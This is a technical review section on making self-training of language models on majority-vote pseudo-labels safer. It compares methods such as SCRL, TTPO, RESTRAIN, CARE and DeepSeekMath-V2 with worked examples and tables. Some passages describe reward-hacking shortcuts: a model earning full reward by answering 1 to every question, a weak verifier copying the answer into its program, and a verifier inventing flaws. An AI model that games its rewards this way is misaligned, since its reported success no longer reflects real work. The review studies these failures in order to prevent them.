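Stopping early avoids a collapse, but the model still trains on wrong labels before then. Several groups have tried to make the training safer without human involvement. Some methods use only the votes and the model's confidence, while others add a reworded question, an older copy of the model or a program that recomputes the answer. The difference matters because nobody can recognise a false majority from the policy's outputs alone.

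In the earlier question with eight rollouts, five end in 12, two end in 15, the correct answer, and one ends in 9. Plain voting gives each rollout ending in 12 an advantage of +0.77 and each correct one −1.29.

### Trusting weak votes less

A weak vote can have a strong effect on training. If only 10% of the rollouts share the winning answer, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +3. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, designed a method called SCRL to avoid this:

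1. Sample 32 or 64 rollouts and count the answers.
2. Treat the most common answer as correct only if it has at least 37.5% of the rollouts and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points.
3. Treat an answer as wrong if it has less than 12.5% of the rollouts and the model was at least as uncertain as average when producing it. The average entropy of the tokens measures this uncertainty.
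4. Give each rollout the reward

$$R = p\,L^{+} + (p - 0.125)\,L^{-} - 0.1\,(H - \bar H)$$

Here p is the share of rollouts with the same answer. L⁺ is 1 if step 2 applies to that answer and 0 otherwise, and L⁻ is the same for step 3. H is the average entropy for that answer, and H̄ is the average for the whole group.

This helps when the answers are scattered. In the earlier example, 10 of the 64 rollouts shared a wrong answer, 4 were correct and the other 50 all had different wrong answers. Plain voting gave each of the 10 an advantage of +2.32 and each correct rollout −0.43. SCRL labels no answer as correct, because the most common one has only 16% of the votes. Suppose SCRL labels the 50 stray answers as wrong but leaves the correct answer unlabeled because the model was fairly confident in it. Ignoring the small entropy term, the 4 correct rollouts and the 10 that share a wrong answer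 then each get +1.89.

SCRL doesn't help with the eight-rollout question. The answer 12 appears in 62.5% of the rollouts and has a lead of 37.5 percentage points, so it passes both tests. Its reward falls from 1 to 0.625, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the reduction. Without the entropy term, the advantages are still +0.77 and −1.29.

With 32 rollouts per question, SCRL raised Qwen2.5-3B's average over five benchmarks to 34.7%, compared with 33.1% for TTRL. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% with SCRL and 41.6% with TTRL, but 5.4 points of that 7.7-point gap came from Minerva, where TTRL broke down during training. The smaller model did worse with SCRL than with TTRL on Minerva. Yan and colleagues think its answers there were so scattered that SCRL too rarely accepted any of them as correct.

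The negative labels seem to matter more than the thresholds for accepting a majority. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-3B started at 1.9% and reached 8.4% with the full method. It reached 3.9% without the thresholds and fell to 1.2% without the negative labels. On AMC, almost all the negative labels were accurate. Rare, uncertain answers are usually wrong, but ruling them out doesn't show which of the common answers is right.

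Wang and colleagues, who separated false majorities from unlucky samples in their analysis, aimed their own method at the unlucky samples. PC-Dr.DPO builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the "winner" more probable relative to the "loser". Here the winner is usually a rollout with the majority answer and the loser is one with another answer. For each pair, ν is a score between 0 and 1 that rises as the policy shifts towards the winner. The loss for a question with N pairs is

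$$\mathcal{L} = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nu_i^{1/\beta}\right), \qquad \beta = 2\kappa$$

where κ is the share of rollouts with the majority answer. A weak majority gives a small β, which puts more weight on pairs that the policy already orders correctly according to the vote. Those pairs need less correction, so the update tends to be smaller. For two pairs with ν at 0.8 and 0.4, the average correction falls from 0.36 when κ is 0.9 to 0.28 when κ is 0.25.

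The method measures ν against the policy at the start of each training step, so at the first update every ν is exactly 0.5 and β makes no difference. Even this modest effect can appear only in later updates within the same step, once the policy has changed a little. Still, when Wang and colleagues held β constant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500.

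PC-Dr.DPO also stores the rollouts the first time a question gets a unanimous answer. If a later vote disagrees, the model trains on the stored rollouts instead. This raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's final accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4%. Storing the rollouts protects the model against forgetting, but it also preserves the unanimous answer when that answer is wrong.

Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Two of the 24 are ties on AIME 2025 in which every method collapsed.

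### Why confident mistakes get through

If seven of eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, SCRL treats it as correct and PC-Dr.DPO applies nearly its full update. Both methods use agreement to judge whether another sample would produce the same vote, so a large majority for a wrong answer passes easily.

Refining the vote in other ways has the same limitation. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) describes a training-free method that discards unpromising rollouts before the final vote. This changed the final answer in only 0.2% of cases when more than half of the original rollouts agreed, but in 49.1% when the leading answer had less than a quarter of them.

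*Hi-TTRL* (2026) takes a preliminary vote on some of the rollouts, then starts further rollouts with hints that encourage more agreement if there was too little, or more variety if there was too much. More variety gives a correct answer with few or no votes another chance, but the preliminary vote doesn't show whether the leading answer is correct. *CoRE* (2026) also uses only the model's own signals, but chooses the label with a rule other than majority voting.

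### Penalising the rollouts that disagree

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *TTPO* that when Qwen3-1.7B trained on AIME 2026, its majority answer was wrong on about 85% of the questions. On those questions, about 79% of the rollouts that disagreed with the majority were also wrong, which is the "lucky hit" that Zuo and colleagues described. Wang, Lu and colleagues conclude that penalising disagreement with the majority is usually safe, but that a wrong label is a poor guide to what the model should write.

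Their method, TTPO, therefore treats the two groups differently. Qwen3 models can answer directly or in a "thinking mode" that produces long reasoning first, and TTPO uses both:

1. Sample 64 rollouts with thinking mode off, and take the majority answer.
2. Choose eight rollouts for training, half that agree with the majority and half that disagree, preferring short ones.
3. Give a frozen copy of the original model the question and the majority answer, with thinking mode on. This copy is the teacher.
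4. On the agreeing rollouts, move the policy's probability for each next token towards the teacher's.
5. On the disagreeing rollouts, apply only GRPO's penalty, and only to the half of the tokens that look most like confident errors.

The loss adds the two parts together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{\text{agree}} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t) \;+\; 0.1 \sum_{\text{disagree}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{penalty}}\right)$$

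B is the number of rollouts in the batch, T is the number of tokens in a rollout, and q and p are the teacher's and the policy's probabilities. The weight w is larger where the policy is uncertain or differs from the teacher.

Even when 79% of the rollouts that disagree with the vote are wrong, penalizing them can make the correct answer less likely. On a question with a false majority, every correct rollout disagrees with the vote and can be penalized, while the majority's wrong answer never is. Suppose a model gives the majority's wrong answer 30% of the time, the correct one 15%, and other wrong answers 55%, so that 79% of the disagreeing rollouts are wrong. If training cuts the probability of every disagreeing answer by a tenth, the correct answer falls from 15% to 13.5% and the majority's wrong answer rises from 30% to 37%.

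The argument is even weaker when there are few possible answers. In the eight-rollout question, only one of the three disagreeing rollouts is wrong, and when the majority answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong, every disagreeing rollout is right.

The case for the other half of the method is stronger. The teacher is given the same answer that the agreeing rollouts reached, so it is unlikely to push them towards a different one. Even if the answer is wrong, the policy may mostly learn to reason as the model does in thinking mode.

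Most of TTPO's gain seems to come from imitating thinking mode. On AIME 2026, TTPO raised Qwen3-1.7B from 37.8% to 48.9%. The model still reached 45.7% when the teacher didn't see the majority answer, so imitating thinking mode accounted for roughly 8 of the 11 points. Showing the teacher the answer without penalising disagreement gave 46.7%, so the penalty added about 2 points, which is less than one question on a 30-question test.

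Averaged over three competitions, TTPO raised this model from 38.0% to 45.2%, compared with 40.2% for TTRL. TTRL had no thinking-mode teacher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how wrong votes are treated. TTPO also did better with majority votes than with gold labels. Wang, Lu and colleagues explain that few rollouts match the gold label on hard questions, so the policy has little to imitate. This explanation makes sense if most of the gain comes from imitation, but the result isn't evidence that wrong labels are better than right ones.

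### Giving some credit to every answer

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) also uses penalties, but applies them when few rollouts agree on an answer. It sampled 16 rollouts per question and gave all of them an advantage of −1 if no answer appeared at least three times. A correct rollout in such a group gets the same penalty as the wrong ones, whereas TTPO can penalise a correct rollout without penalising the most common wrong answer.

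If some answer appeared three times or more, they treated each distinct answer as the label in turn, computed the GRPO loss for each, and took a weighted average. More common answers got more weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = u \sum_{j} w_j\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(a_j), \qquad w_j = \frac{g(f_j)}{\sum_{\ell} g(f_\ell)}$$

Here f is the share of rollouts with answer a, and g is a bell-shaped function whose width, σ, controls how strongly the weights favour common answers. The factor u, which stays fixed throughout training, gives less weight to questions on which the original model's answers disagreed.

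If g peaks at full agreement and has a width of 0.5, the three answers to the eight-rollout question get weights of about 0.58, 0.25 and 0.17. The combined advantage is then +0.24 for each rollout ending in 12 and −0.38 for each correct one, instead of +0.77 and −1.29. RESTRAIN makes the harmful update much smaller, but the update still reinforces the wrong answer.

Yu and colleagues used RESTRAIN to train Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 DAPO problems. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 38.0% to 51.0%, compared with 42.2% for TTRL and 51.4% for training with gold labels. RESTRAIN came close to gold labels only because it did better on two science-heavy tests. On the four mathematics tests, it averaged 46.1%, while gold labels averaged 49.0%. With OctoThinker-8B, a model derived from Llama, RESTRAIN reached 35.8% and gold labels 39.6%.

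The method is also very sensitive to its settings. Each row below changes one setting for Qwen3-4B-Base and leaves the others alone.

| Setting | Too low | Chosen value | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the weighting function (σ) | 0.25: 42.2% | 0.5: 51.0% | 1: 37.0% |
| Votes needed to avoid the group penalty | 2: 42.5% | 3: 51.0% | 5: 43.0% |
| Size of the group penalty | 0.1: 44.0% | 1: 51.0% | 2: 39.1% |

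Changing any one of these settings loses at least half of the gain over the starting model, and two of the changes leave the average within about a point of the starting model's. Someone without gold labels would have trouble finding the right values for a new model or subject.

### A second view of the question

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes its pseudo-labels from a source other than the rollouts being scored. In one version, every question has a reworded copy with the same mathematical content. The policy answers both, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other. If a confusing phrase in the original leads most rollouts to answer 12 when the correct answer is 15, the model may well still get 15 on the copy, and the copy's label would then reward the original's correct rollouts.

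In the other version, the labels come from a teacher that follows the policy slowly. After each step k,

$$\text{teacher}_k = \alpha_k\,\text{teacher}_{k-1} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\text{policy}_k$$

where the average is over the two models' parameters. The value of α rises during training, so the teacher changes quickly at first and more slowly later. A third version combines the two, with the teacher answering the reworded questions.

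How much this helps depends on whether the model makes different mistakes on the two versions of a question. If each vote were wrong on 30% of questions and the errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 9%. But the same model answers both versions. If it reads "at least one" as "exactly one" in the original question, it will probably do so in the reworded one too. A model that answers 1 to every question also earns the full reward, because its answers to the two versions match. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels from reworded questions still come partly from the current policy, and claim only that the method makes trivial solutions harder to reach.

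The slow teacher is more independent of the policy in the short run. It starts as the same model, so it shares the original false majorities, but the policy's new errors reach it only if they last long enough. With α fixed at 0.99, for example, it takes 69 steps for recent versions of the policy to make up half of the weighted average that forms the teacher's parameters. The slow teacher is a compromise between the fixed labels that stabilised training for Shafayat and colleagues and fresh votes that can improve with the model.

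The results on Qwen3-8B-Base are mixed. All the methods below trained on MATH.

| Labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Reworded questions | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| Both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 |

Both views improved on plain voting in three of the tests, but neither did on AIME, the hardest, where combining them gave the lowest score. Zhang and colleagues also report stable training where other self-rewarding methods collapsed. Wang and colleagues got a less favourable result with Co-Reward, the Zhang team's method of comparing answers across reworded questions. It collapsed in 3 of the 30 combinations they tested, as many as TTRL did.

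### Running code to check the answers

A program can recompute an answer without knowing how many rollouts agreed on it. Absolute Zero uses an interpreter as its only source of correct answers, but most mathematics problems don't come with a program to run. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes a method in which a language model writes one:

1. Sample 64 rollouts for a question.
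2. Give each rollout to a verifier model, with instructions to write a short Python program that recomputes the answer from the original problem.
3. Run the program. The rollout passes if the program's output equals its answer.
4. Count each passing rollout as five votes and every other rollout as one.
5. Use the winner as the pseudo-label and train as in TTRL.

In the eight-rollout question, the answer 12 starts with five votes. If both rollouts ending in 15 pass and none of the others do, 15 gets ten votes and becomes the label. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of +1.73, the same as with the gold label. If only one of the two passes, 15 still becomes the label, with six votes to five.

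The method beat TTRL in all 15 comparisons, which covered five models and three benchmarks. The biggest gain was for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. On MATH-500 it rose from 73.0% to 74.6%. About half of the AIME gain remained when the verifier judged the rollouts without running code, with accuracy reaching 18.3%.

Verification changed a smaller share of labels on harder tests, with 12.9% changed on MATH-500, 10.8% on AMC and 5.4% on AIME. A good check should change more labels on harder tests, because harder questions have more false majorities. One likely reason it changed fewer is that a problem too hard for the policy is often too hard to turn into a correct program, and extra votes can't help a correct answer that no rollout gives. Accuracy still improved most on AIME for some models, so the share of labels changed doesn't fully explain the gains.

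The interpreter is independent of the policy, so running code catches slips in multiplication, but a verifier that misreads the problem in the same way as the policy will write a program that confirms the mistake. The verifier's judgments were right only 73.2% of the time for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's rollouts. Counting only the rollouts that passed worked less well than giving those rollouts extra votes. When this model acted as its own verifier, it reached 16.7% on AIME, compared with 20.8% with a separate coding model. For the two other models in that test, the choice of verifier made little difference.

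A very weak verifier, with 0.5 billion parameters, made results worse. It often copied the rollout's answer into a print statement, so the program's output matched that answer even when it was wrong. A model of the same size averaged 14.3% with this verifier and 15.7% with plain TTRL.

The clearest success was on logic puzzles about two people who each always lie or always tell the truth. The verifier translated the statements into constraints, and a logic solver checked them. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 52.1% accuracy. TTRL lowered this to 48.6%, while training with the solver raised it to 78.5%. Once the translation is right, the solver can check the answers exactly, a big advantage these puzzles have over most word problems.

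He and colleagues also tested self-verification on arithmetic puzzles, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The source of the reward matters a great deal here. Using the puzzle's true scoring function makes the run ordinary training with a sound checker. If the reward comes from the model's own verdict instead, the model can learn to approve wrong answers, and small models often check poorly, as Song and colleagues found with sudoku. Either way, success on puzzles with an easy, exact check would be weak evidence about problems that lack one.

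### Prevention or delay

Most of these comparisons are too short to show that a safeguard prevents collapse, since even plain majority voting can run for hundreds of steps before it fails. Wang, Lu and colleagues trained with TTPO for 100 steps and reported the best of the checkpoints saved every 25 steps. Results varied less between runs in the tool-verification experiments, but the comparison used the best accuracy after 100 steps, which can hide a later decline. The main evidence for SCRL is that it did not break down on Minerva, as TTRL did, during ten passes through the questions.

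The evidence for PC-Dr.DPO is stronger, partly because Wang and colleagues reported accuracy at the end of training. Their longest runs used 1,351 multiple-choice mathematics questions. The listed settings, 80 passes with 32 questions per step, imply about 3,400 steps. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at 39.5% accuracy and finished at 10.9% with TTRL and 45.3% with PC-Dr.DPO. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct collapsed with TTRL but finished slightly above its starting score with PC-Dr.DPO. These runs didn't include ordinary DPO, so the softer updates, the stored rollouts or DPO itself could explain why training stayed stable.

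RESTRAIN was still improving after 1,500 training steps, while TTRL began to decline after about 50 in the same setting. Yu and colleagues also tried two changes to RESTRAIN's question weights. When they recomputed the weights during training, the model collapsed at around step 100. When they removed the weights, the model at first learned slightly faster than with the full method, and its accuracy didn't drop sharply until after step 1,500, so a shorter test could have been misleading.

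## Trials of human labels and human correction

A person who knows the right answer can recognise when the majority answer is wrong, which refining the vote can't do. But developers use self-training because people can't label everything, so human correction has to work when people review only a small share of the questions. People can supply correct answers, grade the reasoning, correct the checker, or stop a run that is going wrong.

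In most of the trials, no one labels or corrects anything while the model trains. The researchers take a dataset that already has gold labels, hide most of them, and reveal one whenever the method calls for one. This simulated human is always right, replies instantly and never gets tired, so the method would probably do worse with the same number of labels from real people.

### What 500 checks can fix

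Suppose a model has labelled 10,000 questions by majority vote, 3,000 of the labels are wrong, and people have time to check 500. They correct each wrong label they find.

| How people choose the 500 | Wrong labels fixed | Wrong labels left | Error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | About 150 | 2,850 | 28.5% |
| With a rule that picks a wrong label 80% of the time | 400 | 2,600 | 26% |
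| With perfect selection | 500 | 2,500 | 25% |

Even if all 500 checks found errors, five sixths of the errors would remain. If the checks still greatly improve a training run, most of the benefit must come from something other than the replaced labels.

One candidate is a filter for the unchecked labels, trained on the 500 checked ones, which show what wrong votes tend to look like. The 80% rule leaves 2,600 wrong and 6,900 correct labels unchecked. A filter that rejects 80% of the wrong labels and 20% of the correct ones would keep 520 wrong and 5,520 correct labels. With the 500 checked labels added, the error rate would be about 8%, compared with 26% without the filter.

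Training on the checked questions may also improve the model's votes on the others. A model that answers 1 to everything no longer earns the full reward, because it fails most of the checked questions. This protection works only before a collapse, since GRPO provides no training signal once every rollout gives the same answer. The 500 correct labels may also be enough to train the model well without any votes.

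### CARE: drop some votes, buy some labels

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first tested whether wrong votes cause the collapse. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on DAPO, once with gold labels, once with majority votes, and once with majority votes but zero weight on every question whose vote was wrong. Training on all the majority votes improved the models at first, then rapidly made them worse. Label accuracy began falling before the sharp decline. Training was stable when the wrong votes had zero weight. They saw the same pattern with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers.

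This is strong evidence that wrong labels drive the collapse, because the two voting runs differ only in whether those labels count. But the mask adds a lot of supervision, because applying it requires knowing whether the vote on every question is right. The remaining rewards are the same ones that gold labels would give, so the masked run amounts to gold-label training on the questions that the model's vote gets right.

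Some wrong votes should do more damage than others. To measure this, Wang and colleagues define the corrective advantage gap (CAG). If $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout i under the gold label and $\tilde A_i$ its advantage under the vote, then

$$\text{CAG} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(A_i-\tilde A_i\big)^2}$$

For the earlier question with eight rollouts, the two sets of advantages differ by 1.35 for each of the five rollouts ending in 12, by 3.02 for each of the two correct rollouts, and by 0.71 for the remaining one. The gap is therefore 5.28. The largest possible gap with eight rollouts is 5.66, which occurs when every rollout outside the majority is correct.

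A theorem connects this gap to the angle θ between the updates that the gold label and the vote would produce on the same question:

$$\cos\theta \;\le\; 1-\frac{2}{4\kappa G/\text{CAG}^2-(\kappa-1)}$$

κ measures how uneven the rollouts' gradients are. When the gradients are orthogonal and equally long, κ is 1 and the bound is exact. The cosine in the example is then −0.75, so the vote pushes the model mostly in the wrong direction on this question. If κ is 10, the theorem guarantees only that the cosine is at most 0.19. The theorem also covers only one question at a time, and errors from different questions can cancel in a batch.

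Computing the gap requires the gold label, so it can't directly guide the choice of which labels to buy. CARE (Correction-Aware Reliability Estimation) estimates it instead:

1. Sample eight rollouts for each of the 64 questions in a batch and take the votes.
2. Use a small classifier to estimate the chance that each vote is right, from the model's internal activations, the lengths of the rollouts and the way their answers split.
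3. Keep the votes that look most reliable, and shrink their advantages in line with the estimate. On mathematics, this is a tenth of the batch for the smallest model and a quarter for the others.
4. For the remaining questions, use a second classifier to estimate how many rollouts outside the majority are right. This gives an expected CAG.
5. Reveal the gold labels of the questions with the highest expected CAG, up to a budget of 20%.
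6. Drop everything else, which is more than half of the batch.
7. Update the policy with GRPO, and train both classifiers on the revealed labels.

The rival methods also used human labels for 20% of the questions. They chose these questions at random, by the entropy of the answers, by low average token probability, or by the true CAG, which a real annotator could not know in advance. They then trained on the votes for all the other questions. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics tests.

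| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 | 15.6 |
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 26.3 |
| 20% gold, random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 | 26.2 |
| 20% gold, highest entropy | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 | 25.5 |
| 20% gold, lowest probability | 22.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 | 26.3 |
| 20% gold, highest true CAG | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 | 27.6 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 | 30.1 |
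| All gold | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 | 30.1 |

CARE closed between 55% and 100% of the gap between votes and gold labels. Revealing a random fifth of the labels gained almost nothing, which is less surprising given the budget example, because most of the wrong votes stay in training.

CARE also beat selection by the true CAG, although it used only an estimate of the CAG, so better selection can't explain the result. The obvious difference is that CARE drops the doubtful votes, while the other methods train on them.

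### The bought labels on their own

To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues removed the votes from the rival methods and trained only on the labels each had obtained. Every method did better without the votes. Training on a random fifth of the gold labels alone worked better than also training on votes for the other four fifths. CARE still beat most, but not all, of these label-only runs.

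Much of CARE's lead in the main comparison comes from leaving wrong votes out, and anyone who buys labels should first check whether the pseudo-labels help. They can help if the filter is good enough. When the researchers removed the votes that CARE had judged reliable, accuracy fell on every model they tested.

How the gold labels were selected mattered much more on the logic puzzles. Qwen3-8B started at 12.4% and fell to 9.4% when trained on votes alone. It reached 10.5% with a random fifth of the gold labels and 82.9% when they were chosen by the true CAG. Both runs kept the remaining votes. Training with CARE reached 91.0%, and training with all the gold labels reached 92.7%.

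Training made two passes through 17,398 questions, so a budget of 20% of each batch allows nearly 7,000 label requests, enough to cover 40% of the questions if none repeated. A real annotator would have to answer about 13 competition problems before each of more than 500 updates. Someone using a fixed set of labels could avoid the waiting, but couldn't choose labels in response to the model's latest mistakes.

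### Why disagreement is a poor guide to the worst errors

Selecting questions for people by CAG differs from the seemingly natural choice of sending them the questions on which the rollouts disagree most. The following cases, all with eight rollouts and a wrong vote, show how.

| Answers from eight rollouts | Entropy | CAG |
|---|---|---|
| Two alike and wrong, one correct, five others all different | 1.91 | 4.41 |
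| Two alike and wrong, six others all different, none correct | 1.91 | 2.83 |
| Five alike and wrong, two correct, one other | 0.90 | 5.28 |
| Seven alike and wrong, one correct | 0.38 | 5.66 |
| Eight alike and wrong | 0 | 0 |

Ranking by entropy puts the seven-to-one split near the bottom of the list, although its vote does the most to suppress a correct answer. The unanimous error comes last, tied with every question that the model answers correctly each time, so an annotator working down the list will never reach it.

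CAG is also zero for the unanimous error, but for a different reason, because correcting the label would still leave GRPO with nothing to learn from. To fix it, a person would need to provide something other than a label, such as a worked solution to imitate or a hint like the one in STaR. The error also does no direct harm in that GRPO step, but methods that fine-tune on agreed answers would train on it with the heaviest possible weight.

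In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, He, Liu and Sanchez (2026) measured how many wrong answers pass an agreement test. They kept a model's answers only when its rollouts mostly agreed, then compared them with hidden gold labels. The accepted answers were 100% correct on one set of arithmetic problems but only 91.4% correct on GSM8K. They used these answers as examples in prompts and did no training. If a filter with the GSM8K accuracy accepted 6,000 of the 10,000 questions in the budget example, it would let through about 520 wrong labels, more than the whole budget of checks could fix.

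It is sensible to use some of the checks on a random sample of the agreed answers. If 9 out of 100 were wrong, the true share of wrong answers would probably be between 5% and 16%. Checking the sample fixes hardly any labels, but developers learn how far they can trust agreement for this model and subject.

### Labels that guide self-training

CARE collects labels throughout training. Other methods start with a fixed labelled set and use it to prepare the model, decide which votes to trust, guide the questions a model generates, or train a checker.

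In *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested EasyRL, a method that trains a model on easy labelled problems before it labels harder ones itself. They chose 2,000 fairly easy problems with labels and 18,000 harder ones without. After ordinary GRPO on the easy problems, the model answered each hard problem twice. If the two answers matched, that answer became a pseudo-label. If they didn't, the model reconsidered the problem or left it for a later round. Three rounds of labelling and training followed. The method is practical because people can label easy problems cheaply and reliably.

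The reconsideration step is hard to assess. By default, it runs only when the entropy of the answers is at most 0.3, but two different answers have an entropy of 0.69, so it would need a higher threshold or more than two answers to run.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, use labelled questions to decide which votes to trust. On every pass through the data, they record the share of rollouts that are correct for each labelled question and the share that agree with the vote for each unlabelled one. They first train on labelled questions only, then add the unlabelled questions whose curves over successive passes most resemble the average curve for labelled questions.

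The comparison uses cosine similarity, which depends on the shape of a curve and not its height. If average accuracy on the labelled questions rises from 0.3 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, while agreement on a false majority answer rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the two curves have a similarity of 0.999. By this measure, a model that is increasingly settling on a wrong answer can look just like one that is learning. The curves are still useful on average, since Yang and colleagues found that questions with better matches had clearly higher accuracy.

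*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces R-Few, which adds labelled examples to self-play. The proposer receives up to five of them when it writes a question, and the solver trains on both the examples and the invented questions. The solver's labels for the invented questions are still majority votes. The examples are 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600) of a collection of 232,000 questions and answers mined from the web.

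Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) introduced the checker in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*. They had a small model answer 200 labelled problems, then trained a copy of it to predict whether each solution had reached the right answer. The copy judged solutions to 100,000 unlabelled problems. They then fine-tuned the original model on the 2,911 solutions the copy accepted most confidently, a tenth of all it accepted.

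The next table sets the four methods side by side. The tests differ, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method and model | Gold labels | Before training | Self-generated rewards only | Those gold labels only | Combined | Many more gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2,000 | 38.5 | 44.3 | 43.3 | 50.6 | 49.5 (20,000) |
| TRAPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000 | 19.0 | 38.2 | 39.4 | 42.6 | 45.5 (45,000) |
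| R-Few, Qwen3-8B-Base | 11,600 | 49.9 | 53.7 | Not tested | 56.7 | 56.0 (232,000) |
| Small checker, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 200 | 25.2 | Not tested | 26.6 | 30.1 | 30.6 (3,000) |

The TRAPO experiments give the clearest comparison. Training on 1,000 gold labels did slightly better than training on majority votes for 45,000 questions. Adding votes on 3,000 unlabelled questions to those gold labels did not improve the score (39.2%), but TRAPO's selection raised it to 42.6%. This agrees with the CARE experiments, in which mixing gold labels with votes worked poorly unless the votes were filtered. On Llama-3.1-8B, training without labels collapsed within tens of steps, while TRAPO kept improving.

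With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled questions, TRAPO reached 45.6%, practically the same as training with 45,000 gold labels. TRAPO was slightly behind on AIME 2024 and AMC in Yang and colleagues' reported scores, although they say it won on every benchmark. Training on the 4,000 labelled questions alone reached 43.1%.

EasyRL's one-point lead over training on 20,000 gold labels is weaker evidence, because the scores come from one deterministic attempt per question and two more correct answers on AIME 2024 would raise the average by 1.3 points. Removing the preparation on labelled data lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over six tests by 3.5 points, and replacing the selected pseudo-labels with ordinary unsupervised training lowered it by 3.9. Both EasyRL and TRAPO relied mainly on the Qwen2.5-Math models, which can improve even with random rewards. With Llama-3.2-3B, EasyRL's average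 rose only from 21.4% to 24.9%.

The evidence for R-Few concerns the quality of the questions more than the accuracy of the labels. Under R-Zero, the variety of word pairs in the invented questions fell by almost half in the first 50 steps, then recovered mainly because the questions became extremely long. R-Few kept both variety and length steady. But the solver trained for only 100 steps, and no run tested the examples in the proposer's prompt separately from the gold labels in the solver's training, so either could explain the gain. Documents could also serve as an anchor instead of labelled examples. SPICE, which draws its questions and answers from documents, scored 51.4% with the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 50.7% for R-Few.

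Kato and colleagues' result depends heavily on the filter. Without the checker, fine-tuning on all 100,000 solutions gave 25.6%, barely above the starting score. With the checker but no confidence threshold, it gave 27.4%. The label count is somewhat too low, because the researchers used another 500 labelled problems to decide when to stop training. The test also had only 500 problems, so a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

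The checker is supposed to judge reasoning, but its training labels depend only on whether the final answer is correct, so a flawed solution that reaches the right answer by luck counts as a good example. Like CARE's revealed labels, these labels provide corrections only for answers, not for reasoning.

### Expert grades for proofs

A proof consists of its reasoning, so someone has to judge that reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began by collecting 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, having a model write attempts, and asking mathematicians to grade a sample. A complete proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. They used these grades to train a verifier, a language model that lists the flaws in a proof and then grades it. The verifier's reward was one minus the difference between its grade and the expert's.

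A verifier can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while inventing flaws, much as a policy can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The experts therefore also graded the verifier's analyses, and those grades were used to train a meta-verifier to judge whether the stated flaws were real and justified the verifier's grade. After the meta-verifier's score was added to the reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. The quality scores came from the meta-verifier, so the improvement isn't an independent result.

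The model that writes proofs learns from the verifier and also has to grade its own work. Ignoring the format check, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

where s is the verifier's grade, s′ is the model's own grade, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment. A worthless proof that the model honestly grades 0 can earn up to 0.24. The same proof earns nothing if the model grades it 1. Admitting failure therefore pays, though much less than a correct proof.

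As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder for people to find. The DeepSeek team first gave the experts several verifier analyses of each proof, so that they could review suspected flaws instead of searching from scratch. Then it automated the labelling:

1. Generate many independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, take a majority vote among several meta-verifications on whether the flaw is real.
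3. If enough analyses with the lowest grade pass this test, give the proof that grade.
4. If no reported flaw passes, grade the proof 1.
5. Discard unclear cases or send them to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely. The team reports that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks. Experts graded the final model's proofs, crediting it with five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90.

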